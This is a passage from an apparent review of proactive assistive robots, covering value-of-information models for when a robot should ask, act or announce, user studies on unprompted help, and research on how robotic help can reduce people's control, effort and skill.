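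$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 5.5 - 0.05 \times 8 - 1.5 \approx 6.9$$

Asking is still the best choice, but it now loses to waiting if an answer costs more than about 2.9.

Pathak and Krishna had six fairly small, open vision-language models choose whether to ask or act, and varied the stated cost of a question from 1 to 10. On the same scale, a correct repair cost 1 and a wrong one 11. For the two models they studied most closely, the best policy was to stop asking once a question cost more than about 5.3. None of the six models followed such a policy. Three always asked, whatever the cost, and Llama asked only 19–29% of the time, even when questions cost little. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence.

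A model may fail to take into account penalties written into its prompt, as they are in one version of *CATWAY*. That version sets a penalty of 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If these are the only penalties, the robot should ask whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in six. A model that doesn't use the penalties won't apply this threshold, so it is safer to calculate it outside the model.

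The wording of the reply also matters. When Pathak and Krishna replaced replies that used the robot's own terms with everyday descriptions, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Two other models did about as well as before. In one error, a model took "it skidded out" to mean that the object was missing. A kitchen robot may therefore do better to ask "Tea or coffee?" than to ask an open question.

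Sometimes the robot can find out what went wrong from its own sensors, without asking anyone. A simple classifier correctly identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors, but at most 55% of the time from its camera. Four of the six models also diagnosed these failures better when they received the force readings as text. The robot should check its sensors before asking, because this requires nothing from the person.

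Repeated questions can become increasingly annoying, so the robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses an interruption cost that is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose the cost in the kitchen falls from 6 to 1.5 over nine minutes. If the robot faced the same choice again and the person answered truthfully, it should wait for the person's next step during the first three minutes after a question and ask after that.

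### Why reducing uncertainty isn't enough

That robot asks when its uncertainty about the goal outweighs the disruption of interrupting, and it chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. A robot that uses conformal prediction also asks when several options remain plausible, regardless of how disruptive the question is. But an answer, like the evidence from waiting, is useful only if it could change what the robot does.

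Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to take sugar or not, and the sugar is already on the table. Asking about sugar would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking about the drink would remove 0.97 bits. A robot that picks the most informative question would ask about sugar, even though the answer would not change what it does.

REVOIR, a system introduced by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, values a question by how much the answer should improve the assistant's next action:

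1. A language model proposes several things the person might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. The model proposes several questions and simulates how a person with each of those goals would answer.
3. For each simulated answer, the system updates its belief, plans what it would do and estimates how well that would serve the person.
4. It averages these estimates and subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.
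5. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

The value of asking is therefore

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \sum_g b_r(g)\,G(a,g)\Big] - C$$

where $r$ is the person's reply, $b_r(g)$ is the belief in goal $g$ after that reply, $G(a,g)$ is how well action $a$ serves that goal, and $C$ is the cost of the exchange. If the choice is between asking and fetching a box now, the question about the drink is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. The question about sugar is worth 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, which is less than the 2.8 from not asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that maximising information is a special case of their method, in which the only reward is for being certain.

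REVOIR was tested on ADAPT, a text-based simulation in which an assistant makes breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Methods that used training or examples had access to the "familiar people" but not the "new people".

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
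| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Assistant told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 56–59% of preferences, versus 43–44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for new people is the fairer test because the examples for familiar people included their own preferences.

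REVOIR's method of choosing questions probably explains only part of the improvement. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, a version that compared complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting. The researchers set the penalty for each question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. The test therefore shows that a few good questions can be enough, but it doesn't show how well REVOIR performs when interruptions carry a large penalty.

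REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it misses any benefit from remembering the answer. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that stores what people tell it for use on later days. In simulated homes, it helped more accurately than a robot that never asked. In the kitchen example, asking a busy person is worth 1.5 less than waiting. But if the answer is "always tea on weekdays", the robot can fetch the tea immediately the next morning, which is worth 10 instead of 5.5.

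He and colleagues score robots by dividing their accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per decision. This discourages constant questions, but it penalizes every question equally. A robot that is right half the time without asking scores 0.5, while one that asks once per decision and is right 90% of the time scores only 0.45. That ranking would be dangerous for a robot that hands out medicine, though it may be reasonable for one that fetches tea.

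### When it is better to act and be corrected

Asking requires effort from the person every time, but they only have to correct the robot when it is wrong. REVOIR accounts for this by counting what it would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting. ADAPT didn't include corrections after the robot acted, so the evidence comes from a separate test in which an assistant answered ambiguous written questions.

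When simulated users could easily correct its answers, REVOIR reliably asked fewer questions, but users did not always have to clarify less often in total. In one setting, the average number of questions fell from 5.2 to 2.4. Users made 1.2 corrections on average, so they clarified less often overall, and the answers were slightly better. With the tightest limit on message length, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but questions and corrections together rose to 2.2.

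Whether this works in the kitchen depends on $c$, the share of the robot's errors that the person corrects. Suppose a correction costs 1 and the right box then arrives one step later. A corrected error is worth 7 − 1 = 6 instead of −8, so the value of fetching the tea immediately is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4\,[6c - 8(1-c)] = 2.8 + 5.6c$$

A robot that waits can also make a mistake. If the person corrects it, the right box arrives two steps after the start, so the corrected error is worth 4 − 1 = 3. The value of waiting is then

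$$0.9 \times 7 + 0.1\,[3c - 8(1-c)] = 5.5 + 1.1c$$

Acting immediately is better than waiting only if people correct more than 60% of the robot's errors. In the earlier example, coffee drinkers rejected unwanted tea 40% of the time, so acting has a value of 5.0 and waiting has a value of 5.9. The required share rises with the penalty for each correction. It is 69% if the penalty is 3, and if the penalty is 7 or more, acting immediately is never better than waiting.

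REVOIR doesn't estimate $c$ from what people do. In the test with written questions, it set the chance of a correction at one minus the weight of its leading guess. In the kitchen, that would be 0.4, the same as the chance that the person doesn't want tea, so REVOIR would in effect assume that people correct every error. It would value acting at 8.4 when the true value is 5.0. If asking were worth 8.0, the robot would bring the tea without asking, which would leave the person much worse off.

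Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also collected some evidence about how often real people would object. They asked people to read conversations from the experiment and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. That suggests a correction rate of about 44%, although with so few answers the 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 66%. Some of the accepted answers conflicted with what the user was meant to want, which is another reason to treat acceptance as weak evidence.

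The correction rate is also likely to vary with the object. Patel and Chernova instruct their simulated householder to save effort, so the householder may not undo the robot's move if it will soon need the object somewhere else. Someone might leave a misplaced mug alone but immediately move a laptop off the sofa. A designer therefore needs to measure how often people correct each kind of help rather than use one average for the whole robot.

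### Confirming and announcing

Asking for confirmation can also affect how much people trust the robot. *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a video study in which more than 100 people compared three interaction styles for a proactive home robot. Communication and explanation improved trust, but the researchers concluded that the robot may often need to confirm an action before starting it. Participants differed on whether speed or control mattered most. Because they watched videos and were not interrupted by the robot themselves, the study may underestimate how tiresome repeated confirmation becomes.

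A robot can instead announce what it is about to do and let the person object. "I'll get the tea" needs no reply if the guess is right. Suppose listening to the announcement costs 0.5 and an objection costs 1, but the robot can then fetch the coffee without any delay. If $c$ is the share of wrong announcements that people object to, announcing is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4\,[9c - 8(1-c)] - 0.5 = 2.3 + 6.8c$$

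The table compares this with the other options, assuming that people answer questions truthfully and that answering costs 1.5.

| Share of errors people correct | Act immediately | Announce, then act | Wait one step | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 60% | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 8.4 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 8.5 |

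Each row uses the same correction rate for every option, which probably undervalues announcing, because saying "coffee, please" is easier than putting a box away. If people correct 40% of wrong deliveries but object to 80% of wrong announcements, announcing is worth 7.7 and acting silently is worth 5.0. Announcing beats asking only if people object to more than about 91% of wrong announcements, because a robot can detect that its question has gone unanswered, but it carries on with a wrong action if nobody objects to the announcement.

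An announcement can also let people benefit from help they didn't see. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a robot helping a search-and-rescue commander find a medical kit. The commander can't see inside the rooms, so if the robot moves the kit to a nearby room without telling her, she may still search every room and gain nothing from the help. The planner therefore requires the robot to make the person aware of how its help reduces her work, and it also counts the time she spends following what the robot does.

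They tested this with two online studies based on illustrated scenarios. In the first, the robot either showed the commander what was in its wagon before leaving it in a room, or left it there without showing her. When the robot showed her, 25 of 31 people recognised that it was helping, compared with 6 of 31 when it didn't. In the second study, the extra action was to announce that four of the rooms were empty. With the announcement, 24 of 27 people recognised the help, compared with 6 of 27 without it. People also expected much less work when the robot added the extra action. In the first study, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 6.0 on a scale from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy).

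The robot in these scenarios already knew the person's goal, so the studies show that communication can make correct help more useful, but not that it helps people notice when the robot has guessed wrong.

### Displaying what the robot believes

In shared control, the robot can keep showing the person its current guess. In the experiments for *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, people who could see this guess on a screen were more likely to let go of the controls when it was right and to intervene when it was wrong.

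The researchers adjusted the robot's goal inference to account for this change in behaviour. Their model gives each possible command $u$ a cost for a person whose goal is $g$:

$$J_g(u) = d(x+u,\,g) - d(x,\,g) + b(g)\,\lVert u \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the arm's position, $d$ is distance, $b(g)$ is the displayed belief in goal $g$, and $\lVert u \rVert$ is the size of the command. The first two terms measure how much further from the goal the command would move the arm. The last term penalises effort, most heavily when the robot already favours the right goal. Under the noisily rational model, continued steering is therefore evidence that the robot favours the wrong goal.

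For example, suppose the display shows an 80% chance that the person wants the fork and a 20% chance that they want the spoon, and the person gives a command that moves the arm equally far towards both. Ordinary goal inference would leave these probabilities unchanged. With a command of size 1 and $\beta = 1$, the new model lowers the fork's probability to 69%, because someone who wanted the fork would have had little reason to keep steering.

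Twelve people tested the method on three kitchen tasks, such as bringing a can of soda to a mug. They gave fewer commands with the new method than with the display alone or with no display, and rated the robot easier to control and better at predicting their goal. The method also changed how the person and robot shared control, so better goal inference may not explain all of the improvement.

That change is risky because the robot treats it as agreement when the person stops steering, and gradually takes more control. This makes sense if the person has checked the screen, but someone who is tired, distracted or unable to read it may also stop steering. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot announce its goal aloud, or ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo.

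### Asking before help in a New Hampshire home

In June 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* described a robot that asks before it helps. The robot, a wheeled Stretch 4, is in Brenda and Brian Marquis's home in Durham, New Hampshire, as part of a University of New Hampshire project. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. The robot rolls into the living room, asks whether he wants to exercise now, and tells him to answer yes or no. If he says yes, its screen plays an exercise video.

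A care protocol posted on the wall sets out the robot's jobs, which include prompts to wash and reminders about meals and medicine. The robot prompts Brian to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. It combines a planned routine, an observed cue and a question. The routine determines what the robot should offer, and the question lets Brian refuse at that moment. A yes-or-no answer is also easier for the robot to interpret than an open one, and may be easier for Brian to give.

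Interrupting Brian is part of how the robot helps him. He told the reporter that he can't remember to wash, so a robot that waited for a request might never help him with it. In the kitchen example, having to answer a question is only a drawback, but here the question also reminds Brian of something he might otherwise forget. Brenda said the robot had saved her hours of work a day and let her leave the house without worrying about him. This is one family's experience, and the report doesn't include how often Brian says no or how the robot responds when he does.

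## What people think of unprompted help

Brenda Marquis is glad that the robot in the Marquis home speaks first, but one household can't show how most people feel about this. In controlled studies, most people preferred unprompted help when the robot was doing a physical job and already knew their goal. Opinions were more divided when the robot gave advice, had to guess the goal, or joined a conversation between two people. These studies were small or short, and almost none measured annoyance directly.

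### Two tasks in which most people preferred proactive help

In 2016, Baraglia and colleagues had 18 people lay out food trays with a two-armed robot across the table. Each person did two tasks with on-request help, two with reactive help after a delay, and two with proactive help, in which the robot moved objects whenever it could without getting in the person's way.

Thirteen people liked the proactive robot best, four preferred help on request, and one preferred reactive help. Fourteen ranked the reactive robot last, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant".

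Timing may not be the main reason for the reactive robot's low ranking, because that robot also did less work. It moved an average of 1.2 objects in one task and 1.6 in the other, and one object in each task was out of the person's reach. The proactive robot moved 2.2 and 3.0 objects, about half the total, and people who controlled the timing asked for about as much help. Comparing proactive help with help on request is therefore a better test of timing. People were idle longest when they had to ask, and they finished sooner with the proactive robot, but they rated the two about equally on questions such as how natural the collaboration felt.

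Each person in this study had a picture of the finished tray, and the robot's software contained the same arrangement, so the robot didn't have to infer a goal. It could move an object at a bad moment, but it was very unlikely to be working towards the wrong result. In the kitchen example, this would be like already knowing that the person wants tea.

Arreghini and colleagues found a similar preference in their brick-tower study. Their 18 participants saw the colours of a seven-layer tower for 30 seconds and then built it from memory. One of the four bricks in each layer was on the far side of the table. Each person built one tower alone, one with on-request help and one with proactive help. Twelve preferred proactive help, five preferred help on request and one preferred working alone, although people finished fastest alone. With either kind of help, the average rating for physical effort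 fell from 3.2 to about 1.7 out of 7, so many people seem to have accepted working more slowly because it took less effort.

The need for help was easy to predict in this task as well. When people had to ask, 88% of them requested at least five bricks, so a robot that fetched one for every layer usually did what they would have asked for. An operator sitting nearby secretly controlled the robot, which spared participants most of the mistakes an autonomous robot might make.

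Only the proactive robot pointed out errors, so some people may have voted for it because of the warnings rather than the early deliveries. It gave warnings in only 22% of sessions, which suggests the deliveries mattered more. However, a robot that checks for errors can also reassure people by staying silent.

In the tray study, 12 of the 18 participants (67%) said they would rather let the robot take the initiative. As a group, they preferred controlling the timing themselves only when the alternative was the robot that waited for signs of difficulty. Arreghini and colleagues contrast their own result with the tray study, in which they believe most people preferred control, but the two results agree closely, since 72% of their participants chose proactive help. Each study is too small to be conclusive alone. The 95% confidence interval is 49% to 88% for Arreghini and colleagues' study and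 44% to 84% for the tray study.

### Where opinions were less favourable

Peng and colleagues (2019) tested a robot shop assistant with 36 people in *Design and Evaluation of Service Robot's Proactivity in Decision-Making Support Process*. *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes the robot's three levels of initiative. At the lowest level, the robot helped when asked. At the middle level, it made recommendations after customers confirmed they wanted help, and at the highest level it made recommendations without checking first. Participants judged the highly proactive robot inappropriate. Someone who is browsing may not have decided what they want, so the robot may have no settled goal to infer.

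San Martin and colleagues interviewed their 20 participants after the puzzle with the hidden piece. With a human helper, 14 preferred to ask for help and six preferred to receive it unprompted. When they imagined a robot helper, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked the idea of proactive help. The researchers conclude that people prefer proactive robot help, but these equal numbers don't support that. The answers do suggest that people mind unprompted help less from a robot than from a person.

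Nine participants worried that a robot would help too soon. Five worried about continuous help, partly because it might make them less able to work independently. Seven wanted hints instead of complete help, and five of those seven wanted the robot to point to the missing piece rather than fetch it. Pointing is safer when the robot is unsure of the goal, because the person can ignore it. Participants were predicting how they would feel about a robot's help, since any help they received with the missing piece came from a human. The counts come from comments in open-ended interviews, so someone who didn't mention a worry may still have had it.

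Vitry and colleagues put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a child-sized humanoid robot. Every pair received scheduled hints. For half of the pairs, the robot gave other help only when asked. For the other half, the robot replied to everything anyone said, and if nobody had interacted with it for 90 seconds, it asked how they were getting on.

People's overall ratings of the proactive and on-request robots didn't differ significantly, even though sessions with the proactive robot had about 98 exchanges, compared with 29 for the on-request robot. Thirteen of 14 pairs solved all the puzzles with the on-request robot, compared with ten of 14 with the proactive one. Vitry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.077 for this difference, which is consistent with counting each person separately. Partners succeed or fail together, so it makes more sense to count pairs, which gives a p-value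 of about 0.33. This means that a gap at least this large would appear in about a third of such experiments even if the robots were equally good.

### Why the results differ

The table restates the comparisons in consistent terms.

| Study | What the proactive robot did | Did it know the goal? | What people thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baraglia and colleagues | Moved objects | Yes | 13 of 18 preferred it to on-request and reactive help |
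| Arreghini and colleagues | Fetched bricks and pointed out errors | Yes | 12 of 18 preferred it to on-request help and working alone |
| Peng and colleagues | Made recommendations | Probably not | People judged it inappropriate |
| San Martin and colleagues | Nothing, because people only imagined it | Not specified | 11 of 20 liked the idea, and 11 liked on-request help |
| Vitry and colleagues | Joined in a conversation | Only in outline | Overall ratings were similar to those for on-request help |

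The two clearly favourable results come from robots that knew the goal and did physical work. The shop and escape-room robots mainly offered information and knew less about what people needed, so these five studies can't separate the effect of knowing the goal from the effect of the kind of help.

Kraus and colleagues showed 163 people interactive videos of a household robot, filmed from the user's point of view, and let them choose how the user responded. Different groups saw robots with different levels of initiative. One robot helped only on request, one remarked on the situation, one suggested an action, and one went ahead and acted. A fifth varied its approach to match what the researchers thought people would expect.

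In one scene, the user put down a newspaper to answer the phone but intended to go on reading. When the robot began to tidy the newspaper away without asking, only 20% of people let it continue. When it suggested tidying instead, only 23% accepted. This was physical help, like fetching a brick, but the robot had misread what the user wanted.

In a later scene, the user leaves an empty bottle on the table, and most people would want the robot to throw it away. After this scene, people trusted the robot that acted without asking significantly more than they had after the newspaper scene. Growing used to the robot may also have raised their trust, but trust didn't rise significantly for the robots that waited for a request, remarked on the situation or made suggestions. People therefore seem to have trusted the same level of initiative more when it suited the user's goal.

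In the newspaper scene, 65% of people asked the robot to tidy up when it offered nothing, although the researchers had designed the scene so that nobody would want this. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to change their plans when they feel in control. Another possibility is that people asked because it was the only way to see the robot do something. Either way, a request in a short experiment isn't always good evidence that someone needs help.

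Earlier evidence also fits the idea that knowing the goal matters. *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues, 2015) studied a simulated search-and-rescue task. Each person remotely controlled one robot and worked with another, Mary, which chose its own jobs. One version of Mary had to be told what the person was doing, while the other could infer it from camera images and other observations. People generally preferred the version that could infer it. Mary and the person shared a short list of jobs that needed doing, so a wrong inference could waste time but was unlikely to make Mary do something the person didn't want.

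### Physical help and advice

Even correct advice can bother people, because it may suggest that they can't do the job themselves. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this with written scenarios about office software. In the first experiment, 761 US workers imagined preparing a client presentation. In the scenario, they either asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, or received an unprompted message offering it. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". The table shows the average scores; higher scores mean that people felt more threatened.

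| Helper | Person asked for help | Help came unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unprompted offers were more threatening from either helper, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague. Similarly, in San Martin and colleagues' interviews, people objected to unprompted help mainly when it came from a human. The same unwanted advice may therefore cause less offence from a robot than from a person, although neither study tested this with a real robot.

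The second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission makes unprompted help less threatening. The average threat score was 2.47 when people requested help, 2.93 when the software offered to start work and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it had already drafted the presentation. The last two scores didn't differ significantly. A robot that asks "Shall I help?" avoids doing the wrong job, but the question can still imply that the person needs help.

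These effects are modest, and people expect others to judge them on a client presentation. Few people would take a robot fetching a brick from across the room as a comment on their competence. The same action could feel different to someone worried about losing their independence, but none of these studies specifically recruited such people.

### Expertise and company

In the escape room, people's experience with robots seemed to affect which robot they preferred. Those with little experience rated the proactive robot as more competent and felt less discomfort with it, while those with more experience rated the on-request robot as more intelligent. Introverts also rated the proactive robot as more competent, while extroverts found the on-request robot more likeable. Vitry and colleagues suggest that people who feel unsure of a situation welcome a robot that takes the lead, and that more confident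 people would rather decide when to consult it.

This explanation is plausible but tentative. Vitry and colleagues used 12 measures (four puzzle times and eight rating scales) and divided people into eight overlapping subgroups, which allows up to 96 comparisons. About five of those would appear significant by chance. Vitry and colleagues report about 18 significant results, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. But some subgroups had only five to ten people in one of the conditions, many of the measures are related, and partners shared the same session.

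Experience with language models also affected speed. Experienced users averaged 9.7 minutes on the second puzzle with the on-request robot and 15.1 minutes with the proactive one. The robot had no special information about that puzzle, so it helped mainly by reasoning. Vitry and colleagues think these users knew how to ask a language model useful questions, and that the proactive robot made this harder by responding to remarks the partners meant for each other.

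On the fourth puzzle, the same group was faster with the proactive robot. The researchers attribute this to selection, because many of the slower pairs with that robot never got that far. A designer who compared only times on the last puzzle could conclude that proactive help was better, even though more of the pairs who received it failed to finish.

San Martin and colleagues' participants had a similar view about expertise, and one said that an expert wouldn't want the robot to help "very soon". Experts are less likely to be having difficulty when they pause, and they have less to gain from advice. This argument is weaker for physical help. An expert cook may not need to be told which pan to use, but may still be happy for a robot to bring it.

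Vitry and colleagues didn't test anyone alone with the robot, so it is harder to tell what difference a second person makes. The proactive robot treated suggestions meant for a partner, such as "maybe it's behind the shelf", as addressed to itself, a mistake it can't make when one person works in silence.

### Novelty, age, speed and short sessions

Other features of these experiments could have made proactive help look better or worse than it would in daily life.

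People may enjoy watching a robot act by itself the first few times. The tray and tower studies both varied the order of the conditions, so the excitement of meeting the robot shouldn't have favoured any one condition. But a robot that acts on its own may be more of a novelty than one that waits. In the escape-room study, the people who favoured the proactive robot tended to be new to robots, which is consistent with this. They may also have been less sure what to ask for, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

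The sessions in these studies were short. The tray study fit into a 45-minute appointment, the household videos took about 20 minutes, and the escape room lasted up to an hour. In the tower task, a proactive robot needed to deliver only seven bricks. Someone who finds this help pleasant at first could still find it irritating after hundreds of deliveries, or they might come to rely on the robot and stop noticing it. The change in trust between the newspaper and bottle scenes suggests that a few recent events can affect ratings, so it is risky to project them months ahead.

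Most of these studies had young participants. Everyone in the tray study was between 18 and 35, and the average age was 33 in the tower study and 28 in both the puzzle and escape-room studies. Participants in the household video study were older, with an average age of 41, and showed no clear preference for proactive help. Age may not be the reason, because this was also an online study with a different task and some deliberately unwanted help. Even its participants were no older than 65, so none of these studies shows what people in their eighties think of a robot that helps unprompted.

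A slow robot makes on-request help look worse because the person has to wait for the whole movement after asking, whereas a proactive robot can start while the person is doing something else. In the tray study, the robot was far slower than its human partners, who had to record each step on a tablet and could do so while it moved. One participant deliberately slowed down to give the robot time to help. In the tower study, however, most people didn't think the robot was too slow, and they finished no sooner with proactive help than with on-request help. Two-thirds still preferred proactive help, so the robot's speed can't fully explain the preference.

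None of these studies tested people who depended on a robot for something they couldn't do themselves. When the robot missed a chance to help, participants had a short walk or a longer game. Someone who can't lift a fork could be left with a cold meal, and might accept many more false alarms to avoid that. They might also resent each false alarm more if they couldn't easily stop the robot.

### What the studies measured about annoyance

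A preference shows which option someone liked better overall, but not how much each one annoyed them. Suppose on-request help is worth 3 to someone after subtracting the effort of asking, and proactive help is worth 10 before subtracting any annoyance. They would choose proactive help whether the annoyance was 0 or 6, and the researcher would record the same vote in both cases. Designers therefore can't use these votes to estimate how much an interruption annoys people, which is one of the things they need to set the action threshold.

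The questionnaires covered feelings related to annoyance. Baraglia and colleagues asked about helpfulness, fluency and how natural the collaboration felt, but not about annoyance itself. Arreghini and colleagues asked about anxiety, comfort, boredom and control. People felt about equally in control with proactive help (6.0 out of 7) and on-request help (6.2), although those who preferred on-request help said they wanted more control. Vitry and colleagues measured discomfort, and Harari and Amir measured threats to people's sense of competence. Kraus and colleagues came closest to measuring annoyance. They used a satisfaction scale whose standard version includes a rating from "nice" to "annoying", but they report only the combined score, which didn't differ clearly between the robots.

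The most direct comments about annoyance are the six complaints about very prompt help in the puzzle study, but those participants were only imagining a robot's help.

Studies of mental workload have produced conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that workload was slightly but not significantly higher with the proactive version of Mary. Edgar and colleagues, who used pupil size to measure workload, found that it was lower with proactive robots, which also improved the team's performance. But a robot that reduces workload can still annoy people, for example by reaching across the table.

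People's efforts to stop a robot are probably better evidence. In the newspaper scene, about 80% of people stopped the robot that had started tidying, so they objected strongly enough to act, though they only had to click on an option. In a real living room, they would have to interrupt their phone call or get up, and some would probably let the robot take the newspaper. A count of corrections would then miss their annoyance, just as it would miss that of a coffee drinker who accepts the tea.

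## How help can reduce control, effort and skill

Someone can enjoy a robot's help and still lose something by accepting it. If a robot makes their tea every morning, they may have less say over what they drink, move less than is good for them, or gradually lose the ability or confidence to make tea alone. They could still report complete satisfaction because they get the tea and like it.

Most of the evidence on these harms concerns human carers or robots following people's instructions. It shows what can happen when a helper does more of a task, but it applies only indirectly to robots that help before anyone asks.

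### Less control over what happens

A robot that acts early makes a choice for the person, who can only accept the result or undo it. In the kitchen example, the person wants coffee on 40% of mornings but accepts unwanted tea 60% of the time. A robot that fetches tea immediately leaves them with the wrong drink on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of mornings. If it waits one step, it chooses wrongly only 10% of the time, which leaves them with the wrong drink on 6% of mornings, assuming they accept unwanted coffee as often as unwanted tea.

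A robot that takes over the work can also reduce people's sense of control, even when they have chosen the goal. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group steered the arm manually. The other used an autonomous mode, clicking on an object in a camera image for the robot to pick up. By the end, both groups took about the same time to complete tasks. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but its users weren't correspondingly more satisfied.

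Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' earlier report on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, gives scores for how the robot affected people's lives, on a scale from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive).

| Average score | Manual | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Overall | 2.19 | 2.00 |

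The overall gap of 0.19 is much smaller than the standard deviation in the autonomous group (0.67), and self-esteem was higher in that group, so these scores don't show that people preferred manual control. Still, saving people a lot of effort doesn't necessarily make them much happier with a robot. In interviews, participants saw the benefits of the autonomous mode but also liked being in charge.

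People may also be less forgiving of a robot's poor performance than of their own. In the autonomous group, those who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (correlation −0.90). In the manual group, the correlation was −0.30 and not statistically significant. If this pattern holds in larger studies, designers should give a robot's mistake more weight than the same mistake by the person, which would raise the action threshold.

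*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) looked at which parts of a task people want to control. Ten people with limited mobility ate pieces of fruit from a robot's fork, and another eight watched videos of the robot. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose the food, the angle at which the fork picked it up, the angle at which it reached their mouth, and when it approached. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of the last three choices.

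Participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions. Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but automating just one choice didn't noticeably reduce that effort. Automating a single step may therefore take away some control without saving the person much effort.

One participant, who was paralysed from the neck down, wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, because people eat at different speeds. Someone else might care more about the angle of the fork. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people make this kind of choice themselves. In a pilot study, 17 people, including four with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm shared control with them, and all of them found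 a setting they were willing to keep.

### Less effort

Assistive robots are usually meant to save effort, but saving effort becomes a problem when the effort itself is useful, as it is for someone relearning to move an arm after a stroke. Rehabilitation robots support or guide a patient's limb during exercises, and their designers have studied for decades what happens when the robot does too much.

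In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) defines *slacking* as an automatic, gradual reduction in effort when a movement is going well. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, a 2009 survey, describes a robot that learned how much force each stroke patient needed to follow a path. The patients let it do most of the work of lifting their arms. When engineers changed the robot to keep reducing its force whenever the arm was close to the path, patients put in more effort and their movements became only slightly less accurate.

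This approach is *assist-as-needed* control. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (2026) describes it as giving help only when performance falls below an acceptable level. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a version for walking. Their robot tries to minimise

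$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1} - x_f)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}R_{i+1}^2$$

Here $x_{i+1}$ is the height of the person's next step, $x_f$ is the desired height, $R_{i+1}$ is the robot's force, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the formula penalises that force. The robot therefore has to balance correcting the step against helping as little as possible. Leaving out a term that mainly sets the starting force, the solution is

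$$R_{i+1} = f_R R_i - g\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the error in the last step and $g$ sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The *forgetting factor*, $f_R$, is the share of its force that the robot keeps when there is no error.

Emken and colleagues use an equation of the same form for the person's muscles, with a forgetting factor of $f_H$. When there is no error, both the person and the robot reduce their force, and whichever does so more slowly ends up doing more of the work. The robot's best forgetting factor is

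$$f_R = \frac{f_H}{1 + \lambda K^2}$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the leg. Since $\lambda K^2$ is positive, $f_R$ is always smaller than $f_H$, so the robot should always withdraw its help faster than the person reduces their effort. With the average values from an earlier experiment, $f_H$ was 0.76 and $f_R$ comes to 0.40. After three steps without an error, the robot would keep only 6% of its force, while the person would keep 44%.

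The researchers tested this with ten healthy people on a treadmill. A robotic device pushed up on one leg, making them step too high, and the assistance pulled the leg back down. To measure learning, the researchers turned off both forces without warning. Someone who had learned to resist the push would then step too low for a while.

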